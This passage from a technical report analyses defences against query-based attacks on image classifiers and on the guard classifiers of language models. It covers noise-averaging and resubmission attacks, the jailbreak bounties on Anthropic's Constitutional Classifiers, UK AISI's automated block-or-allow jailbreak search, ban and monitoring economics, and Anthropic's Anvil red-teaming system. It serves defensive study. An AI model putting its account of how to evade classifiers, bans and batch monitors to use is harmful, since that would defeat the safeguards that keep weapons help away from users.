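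The protection therefore depends on the ratio of noise to step, ν/μ. Qin and colleagues prove that the number of queries a gradient-estimating attack needs has an upper limit proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)². The limit is about 6 times as high as with no noise when noise and step are equal, and about 230 times as high when the noise is ten times the step. *Dashed Line Defense* objects that a defender needs to know how many queries are necessary, and an upper limit shows only how many are enough. Qin and colleagues' own results suggest that the limit is loose. At a ratio of 20, it is about 860 times as high as with no noise, yet NES still succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-10 images within 10,000 queries, averaging 1,448 queries per success.

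Attackers can also lengthen their steps. NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the noise and step were both 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, had tested eight query-based attacks and reported that even small noise neutralizes most such attacks. Qin and colleagues reply that such work overestimates how well small noise works because it doesn't account for attackers who adjust their steps. However, longer steps give a less accurate estimate of the slope at the starting point. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5% to 23%.

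### Success rates and lost accuracy

Qin and colleagues then let the attackers choose their best step size and average up to ten answers per input. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with noise of 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255. Square Attack is a random search that changes square patches of the image, and Bandit estimates gradients partly from its earlier estimates. The query counts include only successful attacks.

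| Attack | Success, no noise | Average queries | Success, with noise | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square Attack | 100% | 77 | 90% | 82 |
| NES | 100% | 1,032 | 76% | 3,042 |
| Bandit | 98% | 329 | 46% | 391 |

The noise stopped about half of the Bandit attacks but only a tenth of the Square attacks, which were already the fastest. An attacker can choose the method, so the Square result is the best guide to how much the noise protects a classifier.

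The noise lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74.9% to 73.0%. Qin and colleagues then trained the network further on noisy images, which let them raise the noise to 0.05 with an accuracy of 71.2%, but Square Attack still succeeded 85% of the time. Their strongest combination, which added the noise to a network trained on attacked images, cut Square Attack's success rate to 61%, but accuracy fell to 58.2%.

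In later tests, too, the effect depended heavily on the attack. Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image and used noise of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 network. The noise cut Bandit's success rate from 83% to 12% when they limited the straight-line distance from the original image, but it cut Square Attack's only from 99% to 81% when they limited the largest change to any value. An attack that changes a few pixels succeeded slightly more often with the noise (83%) than without it (80%).

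*Dashed Line Defense* reports better results for noise. After Square Attack had made up to 2,500 queries per image, three ImageNet networks with noise of 0.01 still classified 46% to 71% of the photographs correctly, compared with 2% to 15% without noise. But none of the attackers in that test averaged repeated answers. In ordinary use, noise of 0.02 caused errors on 2.5% to 4.3% of the photographs that the networks had classified correctly without noise. A filter with only two verdicts would probably make fewer such errors, but each would be a new false alarm or a new miss.

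### What averaging costs

Averaging k answers to the same input shrinks the random part of the result by a factor of √k. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested this using Square Attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with noise of 0.01 and at most 1,000 steps per attack. The last column uses a price of $1.50 per thousand queries, the higher of the prices that commercial image services charged in 2023.

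| Answers averaged per step | Success | Average queries | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% | 48 | $0.07 |
| 5 | 77% | 683 | $1.02 |
| 10 | 83% | 1,829 | $2.74 |

Even with a 38-fold increase in queries, the attacker pays less than three dollars. Part of the increase comes from harder images, which are included in the average only once the attack succeeds on them.

Averaging may not be necessary. Javeri and colleagues got their 81% without it, on the same type of network with the same noise and a similar query limit, so the 57% in the first row looks low. In another of Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, the plain attack succeeded on 90% of images with up to 10,000 queries. An attack can work without averaging if its search tolerates some wrong steps. When the number of queries is fixed, averaging can hurt because it leaves the search fewer steps. When Qin and colleagues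 limited NES to 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet, its failure rate rose from 76% without averaging to 78% with ten answers averaged per input.

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a different kind of randomness that leaves every label unchanged. They multiply the network's raw outputs by a random factor m before converting them to probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power m. If the top class is twice as likely as the runner-up, the reported ratio is 8 with a factor of 3 and about 1.4 with a factor of 0.5. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate only from 36% to 43%.

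Most factors in that range are so large that the top class gets a probability of almost 100%, so the answer is little more than a label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence doesn't hinder attackers who use only labels, but they consider this acceptable because such attacks need thousands of queries. That reason is weaker now, since the newest label-only attack needs a median of 39 queries on an undefended ImageNet network.

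Noise in the input can also change labels, and a label-only attacker may then want to know how often the filter flags a given input. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of repeats that is always enough. To get within t of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the attacker needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating how often a classifier flags an input to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes ln(40)/0.005, or about 740, repeats of that input. Halving the error takes four times as many. The inequality covers the worst case, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385. If the true rate is 50%, 740 repeats produce about 370 flags. If each account is banned at its tenth flag, a single estimate would use up about 37 accounts.

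Attackers often need much less precision. If noise makes each verdict in a ten-query halving search wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 60%. Sending each query three times and taking the majority verdict uses 30 queries instead of ten and raises that chance to 93%. Repeating queries works until the search gets so close to the boundary that the verdicts become nearly random.

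Noise gives attackers who see only labels information they couldn't get if the classifier always gave the same answer to the same input. If an attacker submits each input several times, the share of flags falls gradually as the inputs approach the decision boundary, so the attacker can estimate a rough score by counting flags. Randomization multiplies the number of queries this kind of search needs, but it doesn't remove the inputs that get past the filter.

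### Sending the same input again

An attacker can also exploit the noise without searching. If a filter has a 99% chance of flagging a particular bad input each time, someone who submits it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

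A filter that also misses 1% of bad inputs, but always gives the same verdict on the same input, would do equally well in an ordinary test. An attacker would have a 1% chance of getting a given bad input past that filter, however often they resubmitted it.

A spammer who sends a message to 100 people gains little if one copy arrives, but one success is enough for someone who wants to post a banned image or get a single answer from a chatbot. The operator can counter repeated attempts by recognising exact repeats or by closing accounts. If each account is closed after ten flags, an attacker who keeps resubmitting one input to the noisy filter needs about ten accounts on average to get it through.

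Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The defence did worse with fresh noise than with the same noise patterns reused for every query when an attacker only resubmitted images. This was true at every number of copies they tested, including the standard 100.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three randomized defences owed their strength to randomness. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to two of them under white-box attack. The third, which uses an image generator to clean each input, classified 67% of attacked images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns were enough to get the full benefit of varying the noise. Fixing the noise also voids the mathematical guarantee that some of these defences offer, which holds only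 for fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders black-box searches, so their case against it is strongest where attackers can resubmit.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they have this weakness by default. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. For 32% of the prompts, the model's response changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. Some of those changes may be errors by the language model that judged the responses, since the figure was 27% with a different judge.

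The model complied in 5.9% of all responses. If every response were independent, 20 attempts at one prompt would succeed 70% of the time. But at most 38% of the prompts can have produced full compliance even once, counting the 32% whose outcomes varied and any that always succeeded. Retrying helped with only some prompts, so the independence formula overstates the danger here. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success against language models rose with the number of sampled attempts roughly as a power law, although *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the pattern isn't clean.

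### Noise from a secret key

An operator can keep the noise and still give the same answer to the same input, by calculating the noise instead of drawing it:

v = G(k, x),

where k is a secret key, x the input, and G a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. Repeating an input then returns the same answer every time, so neither averaging nor resubmission works on exact copies.

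Several defences use parts of this idea. *MemGuard* (2019) adds noise to a classifier's scores to hide which examples were in its training data, and derives its random choice from a hash of the input. An attacker who knows the hash function can repeat that calculation unless it also uses a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a transformation with a secret key in front of the classifier, so that the attacker may know the design but not the key. The paper acknowledges that keeping the key secret may not be easy.

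*Dashed Line Defense* shows how much an attacker can learn by repeating queries when a defence adds fresh randomness to each answer. Its defence alters the gap between the top two scores, and a random version returns either a higher or a lower false value. An attacker can repeat each query until both values have appeared and then follow the higher one, which always falls when the true gap falls. If the two values are equally likely, seeing both takes three queries on average, though the paper says five. Because of this attack, the paper recommends a version without randomness. *ADS-C* (2026), which alters a classifier's scores to make copying harder, also ties the change to the input, and describes any defence with fresh randomness as "invertible by repetition".

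The weakness of keyed noise is that a slightly changed input gets new noise. Changing one pixel value in a photograph by one brightness level produces a copy that looks the same but gets different noise. The attacker can average the answers to such copies almost as well as answers to repeats, or submit the copies one after another until one passes.

The operator could calculate the noise from a rounded version of the image, so that tiny changes leave the noise the same. But the attacker can still get new noise by changing one pixel enough to cross a rounding step. This hardly affects the picture, so the attacker can repeat it with other pixels and average out the noise. Using the same noise for all similar images would prevent this averaging, but it would also make v₁ and v₂ equal in the formula for h. Most of the noise would then cancel out, and the attacker's comparisons would be reliable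 again.

Keyed noise is more useful alongside stateful detection. An attacker learns nothing new from repeating a query exactly, so they have to send near-copies, which detectors such as Blacklight look for.

*ADS-C* notes that fixed noise also gets the same inputs wrong every time. A user whose harmless photograph gets a false alarm can't clear it by trying again, and an attacker who finds a bad image that passes can share it with others. Changing the key ends both problems but gives everyone a new draw of the noise. If the key changes daily, an attacker with a 1% chance per draw would need about 100 days on average to get a particular image through. An attacker with hundreds of images could expect at least one to pass each day.

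### Choosing among classifiers at random

An operator can keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each query instead of adding noise. The attacker then can't know which classifier will answer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) defines such a system by a list of classifiers and the probability of using each, which doesn't depend on the input. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that running one classifier per query takes less computation than a normal ensemble, which runs every member on every input.

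An attacker can remove much of the benefit by resubmitting an input. Suppose an operator has three classifiers, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, and an attacker has found a bad input that fools only one of them.

| Rule | Passes on one try | Passes within ten tries | False alarms | Classifiers run per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick one at random | 33% | 98% | 1% | 1 |
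| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 3 |
| Flag if any classifier flags | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3 |

With random choice, a persistent attacker has to fool only the weakest classifier. Under the other two rules, they have to fool two or all three at once. That may be easier than it sounds, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Random choice also lets the attacker measure their progress by resubmitting an input. An input that fools one of the three has a 96% chance of passing at least once in eight tries, so eight flags in a row are good evidence that it fools none of them.

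The research gives mixed support for randomness as a defense. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and use of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and reported that this made it harder to evade on spam and intrusion data. According to the 2022 paper, weak tests can make random ensembles appear more robust than they are, because some attack algorithms can miss an input that fools part of the ensemble even when one exists within the allowed distance. The 2023 paper gives conditions under which random choice does help, and a method for training classifiers to be used this way.

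The 2026 tests by Javeri and colleagues, by Dashtbani and colleagues and in *Dashed Line Defense* all cover noise defences, but none includes random choice among classifiers. For language models, the survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) cites a 2023 defence that picks at random among several models, and reports that it cut attack success from 37.5% to zero. The defence would still fail against repeated resubmission if any model in the pool complies with the attack, because that model will eventually be picked.

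## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under human and automated testing

Noise, bans and stateful detection make an attacker's queries less informative or harder to make. An operator needs these defenses less if the classifier rarely misses. Anthropic tried to achieve such a low miss rate with Constitutional Classifiers, the guard models that check Claude's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

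The classifiers' main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. If the steps are independent, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers has only a 0.6% chance of getting them all. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because it works on nearly every question.

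### From written rules to classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post for general readers, the example is a set of rules that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write down both forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, they forbid help with buying restricted chemicals, for example, and permit explanations of high-school chemistry.
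2. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Programs translate and reword these examples and put them into the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Anthropic trains smaller or equally large language models on the results, together with harmless material from contractors.

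The permitted half of the list keeps the classifiers from flagging everything that mentions chemistry. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attackers to supply them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses the same approach for a guard model with public weights, and its rules also protect legitimate contexts such as journalism and victim support. Anthropic keeps its own classifiers private, so an attacker can't download them and search offline for inputs they miss.

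The original system had one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. After each token Claude writes, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.62. The system stops the answer at the fourth token, but the user has already seen the first three.

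A single high estimate at any token stops the answer, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues therefore first train the classifier on its estimate at each token, then gradually switch to the highest estimate up to that point. Using the highest estimate from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token per answer.

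### The first human tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months. Because the estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400 hours, Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". The testers had to find one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

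None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report seemed completely successful at first because a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. It was hard to evade partly because it flagged so much, and Anthropic couldn't have used it in a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that needed less compute, with more permitted categories and new thresholds. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't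 statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

The two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the 4.4% comes from testing the usable version with a fixed set of prompts. That figure may therefore understate what an adaptive attacker would achieve. About 440 of the 10,000 prompts worked, although no single way of disguising a question worked for all ten targets.

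### A public challenge with one universal jailbreak

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a usable version to public attack for a week. Participants tried to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another's jailbreak borderline universal, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for some questions. The four received $55,000 in total.

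A success in the second test is consistent with the lack of one in the first. If none of 183 people succeeds, the true success rate for similar people could still be as high as 1.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a group of 339 would produce five or six successes on average.

The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have looked for users who repeatedly triggered them, reviewed their activity and retrained the classifiers.

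Government testers got more help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early prototypes, unguarded models, internal documents and direct access to classifier scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses one by one, but one discovery led it to restructure the safeguards.

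### Classifying the whole exchange

Many of these attacks exploited the fact that each classifier saw only one side of the conversation. A question and an answer can each look harmless but be harmful together. Disguising the exchange in this way also makes Claude less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32% under two of the attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

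They first replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It judges the prompt alone, then the prompt and answer together as Claude writes. In human tests, this more than halved the number of serious weaknesses per attempt. It also needed 50% more computation, because a larger model had to process all of Claude's output.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If running the expensive classifier on an exchange costs 1, the cheap one costs about a third. Everything goes through the first stage and about 10% through the second, so the average cost is

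0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because a flag there leads only to a second check. It can therefore be a weaker model with a low threshold. However, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the better classifier.

Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe, a very small classifier that uses Claude's activations, the thousands of internal values Claude already computes as it processes each token. The probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, z, of the activations and converts it into a probability. In 2025, Anthropic had tested related ways of reusing a model's internal representations.

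The probe is a linear classifier, like the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked by changing one feature at a time. Someone who can only write prompts can't change Claude's activations one at a time, because changing a single word alters many of them.

A single odd token can produce a very high z, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training. With a window of four, for example, scores of −4, −4, 6 and −4 average −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% probability of harm. The third token alone would give 99.8%. In live use, a running average smooths the scores instead and requires storing only one number.

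Training has another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. The researchers give each averaged score z̄ₜ the weight

exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the second would get 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without being penalised for it, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot.

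In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, weighted nearly equally. The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. The probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all the added compute comes from the second stage. On the same scale as before, the total is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43.

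### What the redesign achieved

People attacked each version for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. The table counts a weakness as serious if one method got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The cost column shows each version's cost as a percentage of the cost of the original two-classifier design, as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues.

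| System | Cost | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system went through about 1,700 hours of testing. The only serious weakness found took 30 hours to discover, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that using the system with Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to the computation.

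The size of the reported improvements depends on the baseline. The 40-fold reduction in computation that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt original refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts every refused query, so it may include some real attacks.

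The evidence that the final system protects better is weaker than the evidence that it uses far less compute. If it were exactly as weak as the original, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%. If it were as weak as the two-stage cascade, that chance would be 48%. These figures assume that discoveries are independent, and the campaigns also differed in their questions and rewards. The final system appears to be at least as strong, but one weakness against five doesn't establish that it is stronger than the cascade it replaced.

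### The automated search of February 2026

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 17 February 2026, reported that the institute's automated search had got past an earlier version of Anthropic's defence using only block-or-allow answers. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. The same search got past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries and $210.

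*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the accompanying paper, gives the target as the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Four days later, Anthropic began its month-long trial of the cascade with a probe, using that model's traffic. The search therefore provides no direct evidence about the final system in the table.

The accounts' exemption from bans matters even more. In a note on the OpenAI test, UK AISI says that it developed and ran the search on exempt accounts, and that repeated flags would probably have closed standard ones. The $330 covers only the queries, not the accounts a real attacker would have lost or the months of research. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

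### Why human testing didn't settle the matter

The bounty programmes tested the classifiers against people, who send queries slowly. Testers of the final system made about 114 attempts per hour. At that pace, 660,000 queries would take one person 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. An automated script can send them for a twentieth of a cent each. Hours of testing are therefore a poor measure of how much probing a classifier has withstood.

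People and programs also search differently. A human tester who gets only refusals has to choose the next idea by intuition, and may give up or move on to an easier target. A program can use faint statistical differences across thousands of answers that no person would notice. More hours of human testing might therefore not have uncovered what the program found.

The two-stage cascade provides the most direct comparison of human and automated testing. Testers in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a method that got the system to answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but needed automated tools and considerable effort.

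Rewards also affect what testers look for. In the first programme, testers could earn payment for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to go further. Anthropic later paid extra for more detailed answers. Testers also knew that the company would see everything they sent and would probably fix the weaknesses they found, so someone with a valuable method might have kept it secret.

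UK AISI points out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. The human tests are still good evidence of how well they do that. Before the classifiers were added, people routinely got past Claude's safety training. Afterwards, 339 people needed most of a week to produce one universal jailbreak. That result does not put an upper bound on what a well-equipped attacker can do.

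### Flags, bans and false alarms

An attack of this size is hard to hide because it sets off the classifiers repeatedly. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries are flagged and the operator closes each account at its tenth flag. The attacker then needs 33,000 accounts. At $2 each, they cost $66,000, or 200 times as much as the queries. That would deter most individuals, but an organisation could afford it, and the distillation campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts.

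The 2025 prototype refused 44% of traffic, so such a ban would have hit a typical user after about 23 queries. At the redesign's refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 100 queries a day gets one flag every 20 days on average and reaches the tenth after about 200 days. If flags expire after a month or two, such a user will almost never be banned. The low refusal rate therefore improves security as well as convenience, because it lets the operator act on a handful of flags.

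However, individual users' rates can differ greatly from this average. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers refused harmless chemistry questions more often, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. A biologist might be flagged ten times in an afternoon, so an operator who bans flagged users automatically would lose many of the people with the best reasons to ask such questions.

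### Monitoring traffic in batches

UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Its researchers doubt that a better classifier alone would be enough, because their search is a general procedure rather than a single exploit that a developer can patch.

Counting flags across the whole service is the simplest form. Suppose a service receives 66 million queries a day and flags 0.05% of them, or 33,000. An attacker who spreads 660,000 queries over ten days adds only 0.1% to the traffic, but if half of those queries are flagged, the daily number of flags doubles. Using thousands of accounts doesn't change this total. Spreading the same queries over 200 days would raise the daily number of flags by only 5%, which could go unnoticed in normal variation.

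An operator can also look at what the queries have in common. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 conference paper, compares the activations that a batch of prompts produces inside a model with those from a batch known to be free of attacks. A statistical test then checks whether the two batches differ by more than chance would explain. The operator needs no examples of attacks, but the signal weakens as the share of harmless prompts in the batch grows.

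Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts as it arrives. It somewhat resembles the image detectors that search for near-copies, but it compares meanings. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then groups the request with similar ones, and if a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model examines them together.

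Suppose the ordinary monitor blocks any request that scores 0.9 or higher, and the language model examines a group of related requests when its five highest scores total at least 2. If five accounts each send a related request that scores 0.45, the total is 2.25 and the language model examines the group, although the monitor would not have blocked any of the requests alone.

In simulated traffic, this monitor caught misuse spread across accounts about 30% earlier than a standard one, with almost no delay for around 99% of requests. Brown and colleagues then let a team with full knowledge of the monitor attack it for two months. They were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it did because the attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. An automated search that sends hundreds of thousands of variants should be even easier to detect this way. But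 the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the main tests had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, far fewer than a large service has.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) studies misuse that no single request reveals. It proves that if attackers can keep retrying from accounts the service can't link, no monitor that relies on the requests alone, however good its analysis, can both stop them and keep false blocks rare. The operator also needs something such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. Automated searches leave more evidence than such misuse because many of their queries get flagged, but they also become easier when accounts are free.

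### What the companies changed

UK AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about its results at least six weeks before publication. Both companies reproduced the attack and developed defences, which the institute is still testing with them. The institute withheld parts of the method and the attack strings. Neither the companies nor UK AISI has described the new defences in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge how much an attacker would now have to spend.

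Anthropic already combined classifiers with analysis across conversations. It describes using automated summaries of many conversations to find patterns of misuse and ban the accounts involved. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, and says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

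Anthropic has also kept changing the classifiers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier resists a search that adapts to its verdicts.

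A month later, the company loosened its safeguards to reduce false alarms. It cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). For most biologists, flags should now be rare enough to be a useful sign of misuse. Virologists and toxicologists will still trigger the classifiers during legitimate work, so an operator who counts flags will need another way to tell them from attackers.

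## Anvil, a language model that tests safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those hundreds of participants, including state-sponsored teams. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. In November it presented Anvil, a system in which Claude models attack the safeguards of other Claude models.

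Human testers had been finding less as the safeguards improved. The Chinese technology site 智东西 gives examples in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), its summary of Anthropic's post. In one bounty, testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight biology questions and weaker ones for three others. Two outside teams spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. A developer may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers can spend months on it afterward.

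### How Anvil searches

Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions that attack the target model and its classifiers in parallel. In each one, the attacking Claude sends a request, reads the reply and decides what to try next. Researchers can also give it ideas to start from.

Anvil can read whatever the target writes, whereas UK AISI's search used only block-or-allow answers. A partial or evasive answer may therefore give Anvil more information than a bare refusal would. Anvil also starts with Claude's knowledge of language, biology and software, while a generic search has to use queries to find out which changes matter.

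According to 智东西, Anvil generally got past a larger share of the safeguards it attacked when the underlying Claude model was stronger. A safeguard that holds against one generation of Claude therefore needs testing again with the next, even if neither the safeguard nor Anvil's design has changed.

### Access that outsiders lack

In Anthropic's tests on 124 cyber tasks, Anvil completed 118, while Anthropic's best earlier automated system completed 75 on a similar budget. 智东西 reports that the older system lacked tools for probing classifier scores and exploring complex strategies. This implies that Anvil had such tools, and so probably saw classifier scores, though 智东西 doesn't say so outright.

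Ordinary users don't see these scores. Some of the rise from 75 to 118 may come from access to them rather than from better reasoning, and an outsider with a similar system would probably need more requests.

Anthropic also has no reason to ban its own test accounts. Generous access suits a developer trying to find weaknesses before others do, but it makes Anvil's counts more useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard than for predicting how much effort a criminal would need.

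The attacking model's own safeguards also make an attack harder. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked as many as 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. Someone running a copy of Anvil on an ordinary Claude account would lose nearly every session before it achieved anything. Anvil used about 649 sessions in one of the tests described below. If only 3% of sessions got through, an outsider would have to start about 21,600 to get that many. If each blocked session raised one flag and ten flags used up an account, the attempt would take about 2,100 accounts.

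An outsider who adapted the sessions to avoid these blocks might do better than 3%. They could also use a model with public weights and no safeguards. In that case, the blocks protect only to the extent that guarded models are more capable than public ones, because the attacks depend heavily on the attacking model's ability. The blocks also hinder honest outside testers, who would need Anthropic's permission to repeat its experiments with Anthropic's models.

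### The biology comparison

Anvil attacked three generations of the biology classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, using the same eight questions as the bounty participants. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) explains that, for each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, Anthropic compared Anvil's result with the best human submission from the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anvil's jailbreak was more severe in 23 combinations and equally severe in the remaining one. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

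In some ways this comparison favours the human participants, because Anvil had to beat the best submission from a whole programme. Anthropic also wrote down its criterion in February, before it had the results. 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average at the same number of requests, so it didn't win just by sending more of them.

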